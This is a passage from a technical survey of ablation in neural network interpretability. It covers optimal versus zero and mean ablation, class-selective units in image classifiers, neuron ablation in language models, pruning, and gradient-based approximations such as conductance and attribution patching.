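Here M(x) is the intact network's output, L measures how far the ablated network's output is from M(x), and E is the average over the task's inputs. For language models, they use the KL divergence as L, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when the two match. They find a* by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent, with the network's weights fixed. The average loss at a* is the loss gap.

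Let a* be the constant replacement value with the smallest loss gap. No method whose replacement values are independent of the current input can have a smaller gap than a*. Zero and the mean are constants, so this holds for them by definition. Resampling uses a randomly chosen constant, so its gap is an average of the gaps for those constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. The proof doesn't cover activation patching from a matched input, because that replacement depends on the current input.

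A replacement can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the network was using. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the network responds as if to another input or produces activations unlike any in training. In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is missing, the network can do no better than give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher writes in the component's activation from the other input, the network gives the wrong answer a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite.

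Li and Janson compared the methods on every attention head and two-layer block of GPT-2 small, using the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names:

| Replacement value | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with matched input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Dataset mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random input | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
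| Matched input | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Fitted constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By their reasoning, the part of any gap that exceeds the optimal one is spoofing, because the fitted constant carries no more information about the input than zero or the mean does. For the median component, spoofing would account for about 89% of the damage from zero ablation and 67% from mean ablation. The fitted constant also gives the ranking closest to the one from matched inputs, and it doesn't require constructing pairs.

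### Can the best constant hide a unit's importance?

One objection to choosing the value that minimises damage is that it will make units look less important than they are. For the unit that stays near 5, the fitted constant would also be about 5, so the unit would score almost zero even though it keeps the next neuron on. The score would be low because Li and Janson define a unit's importance only by the information it carries about the input.

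The set of inputs matters for the same reason. In the task above, every prompt calls for a name, so a head that only signals that the next word should be a name would have nearly the same activation on all of them. Replacing that activation with its mean over these prompts, or with a constant fitted to them, would preserve the signal and make the head seem unimportant.

The fitted value could also make the rest of the network work in a way it normally doesn't. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility, especially where the network can compute the same answer in several ways, but they think a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task because they would waste capacity.

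Liu and Chen's experiments give some reason for doubt. They studied edits along a direction they had optimised to change the model's answer. On the "he" or "she" task, 81–100% of the successful edits worked mainly through planted pathways when these pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, when they barred the method from using the directions that carry the normal signal, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task depended on abnormal activity in later neurons. Optimal ablation may be less prone to this problem because it tries to preserve the answer and fits only a constant, but neither result rules the problem out.

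It seems best to treat the optimal gap as a lower bound. A large gap is strong evidence that the network uses the unit's information, because no constant can make up for its loss. A small gap is weaker evidence that the unit is unimportant, and the result for zero or the mean is also worth reporting.

### Zero or the mean?

In the best-known comparison on image classifiers, replacing feature maps with zeros did significantly less damage than replacing them with their means. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, removed more and more feature maps from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They calculated the mean separately for each position in a map. Because zeros did less damage, they used them in all their other experiments.

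They don't explain the difference, but their networks used rectifiers, which often output exactly zero. A feature map that is zero on most images resembles the second numerical example, where the mean adds a weak false signal to every input. With many maps removed at once, these false signals could add up.

García-Carrasco and colleagues found the opposite when they pruned GPT-2 small for the task of predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym. When they replaced the removed components with zero, accuracy collapsed once they had cut the model's size by more than about 20%. When they used the mean instead, they cut the size by 33%, leaving only two attention heads and all the two-layer blocks, and still got 100% accuracy. They suggest that zero is more likely to push later components outside their normal range. An attention head has no rectifier on its output, so there is less reason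 to expect its resting value to be zero.

The two findings are therefore compatible, and neither value is the right default for every network. Neuron Shapley, a method that scores filters by removing many at random, uses the mean even for image classifiers. *Thinking Sparks!* sets attention heads to zero as a deliberately aggressive test, partly because replacing them with the mean often showed little difference between groups of heads. That reason is questionable, since spoofing could cause some of the extra difference seen with zero.

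When researchers remove a few highly important components, the choice of replacement often matters little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing the outputs of five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B with zero lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 40.6 points, while replacing them with the mean lowered it by 36.3. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components, and the same group ranked first for recalling facts whether the replacement was zero, the mean or swapped activations.

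Li and Subramani made a broader comparison across five models and six tasks. When they removed sets of components that seemed to matter for each task, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. For sets of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they chose the neurons. Their main conclusions held under both types of ablation.

The choice of replacement can matter much more when researchers replace everything except a few components, to test whether those components are sufficient, than when they replace only those few. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) ran both tests on a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, using the components that a tracing method had linked to each prediction. Replacing those components changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zero, 74% with the mean and 75% with resampling. When Oskin replaced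 everything else instead, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zero, but in only 5% with the mean and 3% with resampling.

Setting the other components to zero gives the most favorable result here because most of the components' output lowers the predicted token's logit. Removing that output can leave the logit higher than in the intact model.

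## What single-unit ablation has found

In the 2010s, researchers often explained image classifiers by finding units that respond mainly to one kind of thing, such as dog heads or bicycle wheels. Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether a classifier depends more on these selective units than on others. They found that it mostly doesn't. This started a dispute, largely about which readout to use.

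### Selective units and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues measured how strongly a unit prefers one class with an index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. If a feature map averages 3 on photographs of dogs and 1 on everything else, its selectivity is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

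"On the importance of single directions for generalization" (Morcos et al., 2018) removed units one at a time from three networks and measured how much the loss on test images rose. The networks were a small one with two hidden layers that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The paper compared this rise in loss with each unit's selectivity, meaning how much more strongly the unit responds to one class than to the others. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units did almost nothing. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing a more selective feature map tended to raise the loss less. In the ImageNet network, too, selective maps mattered no more than others.

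The index gives too low a score to a unit that carries a little information about every class. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with mutual information, which takes that information into account, and got similar results. They concluded that explanations based on highly selective units may be misleading, and that these units may even harm a network.

The correlation of −0.428 probably makes selective units look less important than they are. Selectivity rises with depth in this network, and removing units from early layers does more damage. Pooling all the layers would therefore produce some negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any one layer. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, they found no relationship in the later layers.

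### Networks that memorise

In the same paper, Morcos and colleagues also measured how accuracy on the training images fell as they removed more and more units in random order. They compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them because they no longer have anything to do with the images. The networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer removals. Dropout during training didn't close this gap once the fraction of units removed exceeded the fraction dropped in training.

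Their explanation is that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule, so a random removal is more likely to take out something the network needs. The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on ordinary CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images withstood removals better than the five that did worst.

This suggested a way to judge a network without setting aside test images. Across 192 networks trained with 96 settings, the area under the curve of accuracy against units removed had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. When Morcos and colleagues used that area to choose among 48 settings, they picked one of the five best 83% of the time, but the best only 13%.

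### The bed unit

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the single-unit experiments but recorded accuracy on each class separately. They used AlexNet and the newer ResNet18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

One feature map in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to beds. When Zhou and colleagues removed it, overall accuracy on Places fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

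These numbers are consistent. The test set has 200 images per class, or 73,000 in all, so a 0.2-point fall in accuracy means about 146 fewer images classified correctly. Youth hostels account for 46 of these and bedrooms for 30, which leaves a net loss of roughly 70 across the other 363 classes.

Other units behaved like the bed unit. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although no removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

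Looking at only the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some class will do badly by chance. But chance can't explain why the worst-hit classes matched what the units respond to. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of AlexNet to predict, from a unit's activations, which class its removal would hurt most. When tested on units from two other copies, it predicted the right class for about 38% of them, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. As a further control, they removed random directions in the layer, which did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing units did.

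### Why both results hold

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that more selective units do less damage to overall accuracy. They also found that more selective units do more damage to their worst-hit class. A made-up example shows how both can be true in a network with 365 equally common classes:

| Removed unit | Effect on one class | Effect on each other class | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
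| Selective | −50 points | 0 | −0.14 points |
| Unselective | −1 point | −1 point | −1 point |

The unselective unit is about seven times as important as the selective one when measured by the drop in overall accuracy, but the selective unit is 50 times as important when measured by the drop in accuracy on the worst-hit class. Removing a selective unit may also slightly improve accuracy on some other classes, as Zhou and colleagues observed. These gains make the overall drop even smaller.

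This averaging explains the small damage well in networks with hundreds of classes, but less well in the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, which have only ten. With ten classes, a loss of 50 percentage points on one class would lower overall accuracy by 5 points, which is easy to notice. Something else must have kept the damage small in these networks. One possibility is that several units can each do the same job, as in the toy network EITHER.

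Zhou and colleagues found that a class depends on a small group of units. For each class, they removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal lowered the class's accuracy most. Removing five units lowered accuracy by about 28 points on average and removing ten lowered it by over 40, while removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

### Units that decode a class but matter little

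In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested whether the units that best reveal an image's class are the ones the network uses to recognise it. They studied AlexNet and three other image classifiers. For each class and layer, they sorted the units into 16 groups of equal size, based on how much more active each unit is on that class than on others and how active it is in general. They trained a probe to recognise the class from each group's activations, then set the whole group to zero and measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

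Probes did well both with units that respond much more to the class than to other images and with units that respond much less. Removing the units that respond less had no effect on recognising the class. The damage came mostly from removing units that were both selective for the class and highly active. In one layer of AlexNet, removing that group lowered the rank of "bookcase" by almost 300 places. For the junco, a small bird, the drop did not exceed 60 places in any layer.

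The choice of replacement value may explain part of this, because setting a unit to zero changes a highly active unit more than one that is already near zero. A unit that responds to almost everything except bookcases will often be close to zero on a picture of a bookcase. A probe can use that low activation as evidence for a bookcase, but setting the unit to zero changes very little. Replacing its activation with its mean would be a fairer test of whether the network also uses the low activation. Still, the experiment shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to the effect of zero ablation.

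Hayne and colleagues suggest this could also explain why earlier studies found weak links between units' selectivity and the damage from ablating them. Ranking units by selectivity alone mixes active units that matter with quiet ones that don't.

### Would a network need to learn the unit?

Removing the bed unit shows that this trained copy of AlexNet uses it to recognise bedrooms, but not that a network must learn such a unit. Researchers have to change the training to test that.

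Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, did this by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α · (average selectivity).

A negative α penalises selectivity, so training pushes the units towards responding equally to all classes. A positive α rewards selectivity. They left out the final layer, whose units have to be selective because each one stands for a class. The classifiers in their experiments coped well with the penalty:

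| Network | Training images | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | Reduced by a factor of 20 | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | Reduced by a factor of 10 | Fell by about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity did much more harm. Even the smallest reward tested lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and a large one reduced it to about 25%.

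A network could satisfy the selectivity penalty but keep its class-specific signals by spreading each one over several units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not simply redistributed it across units.

These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues. A network trained without the penalty may depend on its bed unit, even though a network trained with the penalty would recognise bedrooms just as well without a bed unit.

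Later work found that the importance of class-selective units also depends on the stage of training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity in ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, as it learned ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell back in the early and middle layers. A strong penalty on selectivity in those layers reduced accuracy if it applied from the start, but had little effect if it began after the first epoch. When they removed the early penalty after a few epochs, the network recovered, but only after more than 20 further epochs.

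Selective units in these layers therefore seem to help the network learn, even if they matter little afterwards. In the trained network, removing the most selective channels (feature maps) first did less damage than removing channels in random order. The last group of layers showed the opposite pattern, which makes sense because they are close to the output, where the network chooses a class.

### Before and after retraining

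The standard way to prune a network is to remove the units whose removal raises the loss least, and retraining usually follows. In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) trained about 37,000 models to test whether a small rise in loss before retraining predicts good accuracy after it.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is −1 if the lower-loss model of every pair ends up more accurate, 0 if there is no relationship, and 1 if the lower-loss model is always less accurate. Their smallest network had ten filters in each of three convolutional layers, so they could try every possible choice of filters to remove. When they removed two filters from one layer, the coefficient was between −0.60 and −0.76, depending on the layer. When they removed half of the filters in all three layers, the coefficient weakened to −0.14.

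In larger networks with half of the filters removed from most layers, the relationship nearly disappeared. The coefficient was 0.02 for ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 for VGG19 on CIFAR-100, and 0.19 for ResNet18 on ImageNet. For VGG19, 71% of randomly chosen sets of filters gave a more accurate network after retraining than the set that had looked best before retraining.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the loss before retraining is a poor basis for pruning modern networks, but some of their evidence comes from pruning so severe that this loss was uninformative. They pruned a vision transformer in ten different ways. After retraining, the ten versions reached accuracies of 74% to 76%, and in 26 of the 45 possible pairs, the version with the lower loss before retraining was less accurate. But before retraining, all ten had losses between 6.98 and 7.07. A network that gives each of ImageNet's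 1,000 classes the same probability has a loss of log 1000, or about 6.91. All ten versions did slightly worse than that, so the differences between their losses could hardly have meant much.

Results from the small network suggest that the immediate loss is more informative when the removals are mild. None of these experiments tested whether the effect of removing a single filter predicts how well the network would do without it after retraining. For heavy pruning, Feng and colleagues recommend retraining the candidates briefly before comparing them, because accuracy after 10% of the retraining was strongly correlated with final accuracy. They accept that the immediate loss is still a useful guide if the network won't be retrained.

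### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of image classifiers still measure effects class by class, but they mostly remove small groups of units. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of channels in ResNet-50 that tend to affect the output together. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most relevant to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the chosen channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else.

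They also found that they could eliminate a class with fewer channels when they chose the channels by estimated effect on the output rather than by activation. This agrees with Hayne and colleagues' finding that the units that best reveal a class are often not the ones that matter most for recognising it.

Vision transformers also seem to have class-specific parts. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) identifies sets of connected neurons that respond to a visual concept, and reports that removing these sets lowered the accuracy of vision transformers by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for removing the same number of random neurons. *ReMem* (2025) found that the neurons with the most influence on the output in a vision transformer's upper layers seem to be largely class-specific.

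### Single neurons in language models

In language models, the effect of removing one neuron is often too small to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, measured how removing neurons from a small reasoning model changed the loss on its written reasoning. The model had 250,880 neurons in its two-layer blocks. The median effect of removing one neuron was 0.000024 nats, about a quarter of the change that rounding errors alone could cause. Rankings of single neurons on two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons.

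Mishra also found that the effects of removing neurons one at a time don't add up to the effect of removing them together. Removing a group of 100 neurons raised the loss in 90% of cases, but the sum of the 100 separate effects was negative in all 50 groups tested. Mishra takes this as evidence that the neurons' effects cancel. The separate measurements may instead share a small rounding bias, which would become large when summed over 100 neurons. The effects are so far below the measurement floor that it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

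Attention heads are much larger units than neurons, and their effects are easier to measure. But some neurons also have large effects on particular prompts, as the bed unit does on particular classes. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that work together on many prompts. One group of six neurons promotes words that start with a vowel after the article "an". Removing all six on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect.

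They then removed every subset of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group was known to matter. For this test they also switched off nearly all the other neurons in the two-layer blocks of the same six layers. With all six on, the KL divergence from the intact model was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, so single-neuron ablation would have scored each close to zero. Removing all six raised it to 4.56.

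By contrast, removing a single neuron from a group that copies names from earlier in the text raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The neuron might matter less in the intact model, where the other neurons in those layers are on and could have some of the same effect.

Other studies find that some language models depend heavily on a small share of their neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) identified 2,672 neurons in Pythia-160M, about 7% of the total, that have close counterparts in GPT-2. Removing them damaged the model's predictions far more than removing the same number of other neurons from the same layers. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that disrupting a tiny set of neurons made even a model with 72 billion weights collapse, and that performance broke down suddenly rather than gradually.

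The choice of readout matters in these models as much as it did for the bed unit. A reasoning model usually writes its answer in its reasoning before giving it formally. Predicting the final answer is then almost trivial, and Mishra measured a loss on it below 0.004 nats in all four models tested. Removing a head can hardly change this loss, even if the head was essential for working out the answer, because the model can copy the answer from the text.

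Mishra scored the 336 heads of a model with 1.5 billion weights either by the loss on the final answer or by the loss on the reasoning, then removed the 40 lowest-scoring heads. Accuracy on school maths problems was 27.6 points lower with the answer-based scores than with the reasoning-based ones. In a second model of the same size, the difference was 32.2 points. Results for two larger models varied too much to show which scores worked better.

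## Estimating the effect of removal from gradients

Removing units one at a time takes one extra run per unit, and large models have many units. Finding out where in a text each neuron matters takes even more runs, because the researcher must remove each neuron separately at each token position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, which is too many to run the model once for each.

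Researchers often use gradients to estimate the effect of removing each unit. The gradient of the readout with respect to a unit is the rate at which the readout changes when the unit's activation changes very slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives this rate for all units in a single backward pass.

### A straight-line estimate

For a fixed input, we can treat the readout as a function F of one unit's activation h. F(h) is then the readout of the intact network, and F(0) is the readout after zero ablation. Taylor's theorem, which relates a smooth function's values at two points through its derivatives, gives

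F(0) = F(h) − h · F′(h) + ½h² · F″(ξ),

where F′ is the slope, F″ is the rate at which the slope changes, and ξ is some number between 0 and h. Rearranging this gives the ablation effect:

F(h) − F(0) = h · F′(h) − ½h² · F″(ξ).

The first term on the right is gradient times activation. It equals the ablation effect if F is a straight line, and otherwise the error is the second-order term. For example, if F(h) = h² and h is 3, the ablation effect is 9, but gradient times activation is 6 × 3 = 18. The second-order term, −9, accounts for the difference.

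For a replacement value v other than zero, the estimate becomes (h − v) · F′(h), and the second-order term contains (h − v)² instead of h². The estimate should therefore be more accurate when the replacement is close to the original activation.

Molchanov and colleagues derived the same score in their 2016 pruning paper. They left out the second-order term mainly because it takes a lot of computation, but also argued that rectifiers tend to keep it small. This is true close to the current activation, because a rectifier's graph is two straight pieces joined at a bend. However, setting an activation to zero can be a large change, during which later rectifiers may switch on or off.

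### Bends on the way to zero

Suppose the readout is min(h, 1) and h is 2. The readout is flat there, so its gradient is 0 and gradient times activation is also 0. Setting h to 0 lowers the readout from 1 to 0, so the ablation effect is 1. The second derivative at h = 2 is also 0, so adding a second-order term calculated there wouldn't help.

The exact effect of removing a unit with activation h is h times the average slope between 0 and h. In this example, h is 2, and the slope is 1 up to an activation of 1 and 0 after that. The average slope is therefore ½, and the effect is 2 × ½ = 1. Gradient times activation gives 0 because it uses only the slope at h = 2.

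Gradient times activation can also overestimate the effect of removal. If the readout is max(h − 1, 0) and h is 1.1, the slope is 1 and gradient times activation is 1.1, but removing the unit lowers the readout by only 0.1. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) warn about this kind of error in *How Important Is a Neuron?*. Their printed example puts the activation just below 1, where the slope is 0 and the score would be correct, but the overestimate occurs just above 1.

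On the three toy networks, gradient times activation gives the same scores as removing one unit:

| Network | Gradient times activation, each unit | Effect of removing one unit | Slopes summed from zero, each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVERAGE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| EITHER | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| BOTH | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The agreement between the gradient score and removal in EITHER is a little misleading. The output is min(h1 + h2, 1), and with both units on, as in the example above, the sum is 2. Removing one unit lowers the sum to 1 and leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient score of 0 is correct. Removing both units lowers the output by 1, but the gradient score is still 0.

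### Summing slopes along a path

To compute the last column of the table, we start with both units at 0 and raise them together to 1 in small steps. At each step, we multiply each unit's current slope by the change in its activation, and we then add up the results for that unit. The slope is always 0.5 in AVERAGE. In EITHER it is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, and in BOTH it is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second. Every unit therefore gets 0.5.

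These scores always add up to the output, and the units in EITHER no longer score zero. But the scores are the same for all three networks, even though removing one unit does nothing in EITHER and eliminates the output in BOTH. Summing slopes divides the credit for an output among the units rather than predicting the effect of removing one.

Dhamdhere and colleagues apply this idea to hidden units in real networks. They choose a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from it to the actual input x. At a fraction α of the way, the input is x′ + α(x − x′). The conductance of a unit y is

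Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα.

Here ∂F/∂y is the slope of the readout with respect to the unit, and dy/dα is the rate at which the unit's activation changes along the path. By the chain rule, the conductances of all units in a layer sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. For the readout min(h, 1), with h rising from 0 to 2 along the path, the conductance is 1, equal to the ablation effect.

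Internal influence, which Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, proposed at about the same time, leaves out the change in activation. It is just the average slope:

Infl(y) = ∫ (∂F/∂y) P(x) dx,

where P is a distribution of inputs that the researcher chooses. It might be a single photograph, all photographs of cats, or points spread evenly along the path from a baseline. Dhamdhere and colleagues used the path in their comparisons.

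Conductance and internal influence can have opposite signs. Suppose a unit computes y = −x, the output is y, and x goes from 0 to 1. The output falls to −1, so the unit's conductance is −1. Its internal influence is +1, because raising y would raise the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the positive sign a mistake. Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures how sensitive the output is to a unit, so influences need not add up to the output.

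Internal influence is a poor estimate of an ablation effect. The output can have a large gradient with respect to a unit whose activation is already zero, even though setting that unit to zero changes nothing.

A more serious objection from Leino and colleagues is that methods like conductance follow a path from a black image through very dark versions of the photograph. These are unlike the network's training data, so its behaviour on them is unpredictable. Internal influence can avoid this problem by averaging only over real photographs.

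Later researchers have often used approximations to conductance that can be wrong for a simpler reason. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that some recent methods average the slope over the path and then multiply by the unit's total change, which is incorrect if the activation changes unevenly. Suppose a unit's activation h stays at 0 for the first half of the path and rises steadily to 1 in the second half, and the output is min(h, 0.5). The slope is 1 for the first three quarters of the path and 0 for the rest, so these methods give 0.75. The conductance is 0.5, which is also the actual change in the output.

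### A test on 100 photographs

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four measures on an Inception network trained on ImageNet, using 100 photographs. For each photograph, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance and removed them one at a time, recording the drop in the predicted class's logit. They then repeated the process for the other measures. In a separate test, they used each measure to choose a few filters and trained small classifiers on those filters' activations to tell five classes apart:

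| Measure | Correlation with ablation effect | Classifier accuracy, 5 filters | Classifier accuracy, 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |

A filter's activation alone is therefore almost useless for predicting the effect of removing it. Shilov and colleagues found something similar when they searched for groups of neurons in a language model. Choosing neurons by both activation and gradient gave 9.94% on their measure of coverage, while scores based on activation alone gave at most 2.74%.

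Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the test behind the 0.92 correlation favours gradient times activation. Removing filters one at a time is much like calculating a gradient with one large step, since both methods change a single filter while all the others stay on. In EITHER, both methods give every unit a score of zero, so they agree perfectly. The high correlation is good evidence that gradients can predict the effect of removing one filter, but not that either measure correctly identifies which filters matter. The test also covers only the filters that each measure ranked highest, so it can't reveal important filters that a measure ranked low.

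They also removed filters cumulatively in order of conductance. On average, removing 3.7 filters was enough to change the predicted class, and only three photographs needed more than ten. Removing the top ten filters by internal influence changed the prediction for only five of the 100 photographs. They don't give a figure for gradient times activation, which would have been the most informative comparison.

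Conductance did better in the classifier tests, especially with only five filters. But these tests measure how well the filters predict the class, and earlier experiments with probes showed that a network may make little use of the units that best predict a class. Conductance later became an alternative to Neuron Shapley, which scores filters by removing many at random.

### Gradient scores for pruning

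Pruning provides larger tests, because researchers can compare gradient scores with the measured effect of removing each filter. To score a filter, Molchanov and colleagues (2016) multiply the gradient of the loss by the activation at each position in the filter's feature map, average over the map, and take the absolute value. They do this for each image and then average over images.

The absolute value matters because training drives the average slope of the loss towards zero. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, therefore ignores the first-order term and uses the second-order term. Molchanov and colleagues point out that the first-order term still varies from image to image. If it has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its average absolute value is about 0.8σ, so units with more variable effects get higher scores.

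For the VGG-16 network trained on images of birds, the average rank correlation with the measured change in loss within a layer was 0.73 for the gradient score, 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage, 0.56 for average activation and 0.27 for weight size. Across all layers, the raw gradient score had a correlation of only 0.14, because its scale varies with depth. Rescaling the scores in each layer raised this to 0.73.

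The gradient score's advantage over weight size was small for AlexNet trained on ImageNet, where its correlation within layers was 0.58, compared with 0.57 for weight size.

Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) revised the score in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* and got much higher correlations. They multiply each feature map by a gate, a number fixed at 1, and calculate the slope of the loss with respect to the gate. This slope equals the sum of gradient times activation over the whole map. They square it to estimate the squared change in loss from setting the gate to 0.

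| Network | Rank correlation within layers | Rank correlation across all layers | Across all layers, weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.870 | 0.965 | 0.587 |
| VGG11 | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.812 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.849 | 0.932 | 0.300 |

The paper's headline figure of more than 93% refers to the correlations across all layers, which can be high partly because some layers matter much more than others. The correlations within layers are still high, and they are a better guide to how well the score distinguishes neighbouring filters.

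The position of the gate mattered a lot. In ResNet-18, the correlation for the first convolution in each block was 0.955 with the gate after a batch normalisation layer, but only 0.275 with the gate before it. Batch normalisation rescales each feature map to a standard mean and spread, so it probably undoes any slight reduction in the map's values. The slope would then be close to zero, even though removing the map altogether still has an effect.

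Gradient scores also go out of date as pruning proceeds. In ResNet-18, scores calculated once at the start did clearly worse than scores recalculated after each round of removals. In ResNet-101, removing 10,000 filters in one step led to an error rate 0.68 percentage points higher than removing them gradually, even after retraining. Measured ablation effects go out of date in the same way.

### Attribution patching

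Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced for language models, applies the same approximation to activation patching. If a unit's activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on a matched prompt, the estimated effect of replacing a with a′ is

(a − a′) · ∂m/∂a,

with the slope taken on the original prompt. For a unit with many activations, such as an attention head, one multiplies each difference by its own slope and adds up the results. The method needs one forward pass for each prompt and one backward pass, however many units there are.

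Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia language models with up to 12 billion weights. They were mainly concerned with false negatives, units with a large effect but a low estimate. A researcher can easily detect false positives by patching the units with the highest estimates, but that won't reveal an important unit with a low estimate.

Saturated attention is one cause of false negatives. An attention head weights each earlier token by comparing a query from the current position with a key from the earlier one. A softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights between 0 and 1. When a weight is already close to 1, a small change in the score barely changes the weight.

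If only one key's score varies, its softmax weight follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose the score is 6, which gives a weight of 0.998, and patching the key lowers the score to −2. The weight then falls by 0.88, to 0.12. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the straight-line estimate of the fall is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, which is about 45 times too small.

To fix this, Kramár and colleagues calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the straight-line estimate only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together adds less computation than two forward passes. In the example, they would multiply the true change in the attention weight, 0.88, by the readout's slope with respect to that weight.

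False negatives can also occur when a unit's effects along different routes nearly cancel. Suppose a unit raises the readout by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

Their remedy, GradDrop, applies a form of dropout to the backward pass only. It sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, recalculates every unit's estimate, and repeats this for each of the L layers. For each unit, it then adds up the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1. Unlike ordinary dropout, GradDrop doesn't choose what to drop at random.

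In a 12-layer model, the unit in the example would get an estimate of 10 when GradDrop blocks the layer responsible for the indirect effect, 0 when it blocks the unit's own layer, and 0.1 when it blocks each of the other ten layers. These estimates add up to 11, and dividing by 11 gives 1. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence, but the unit no longer looks unimportant.

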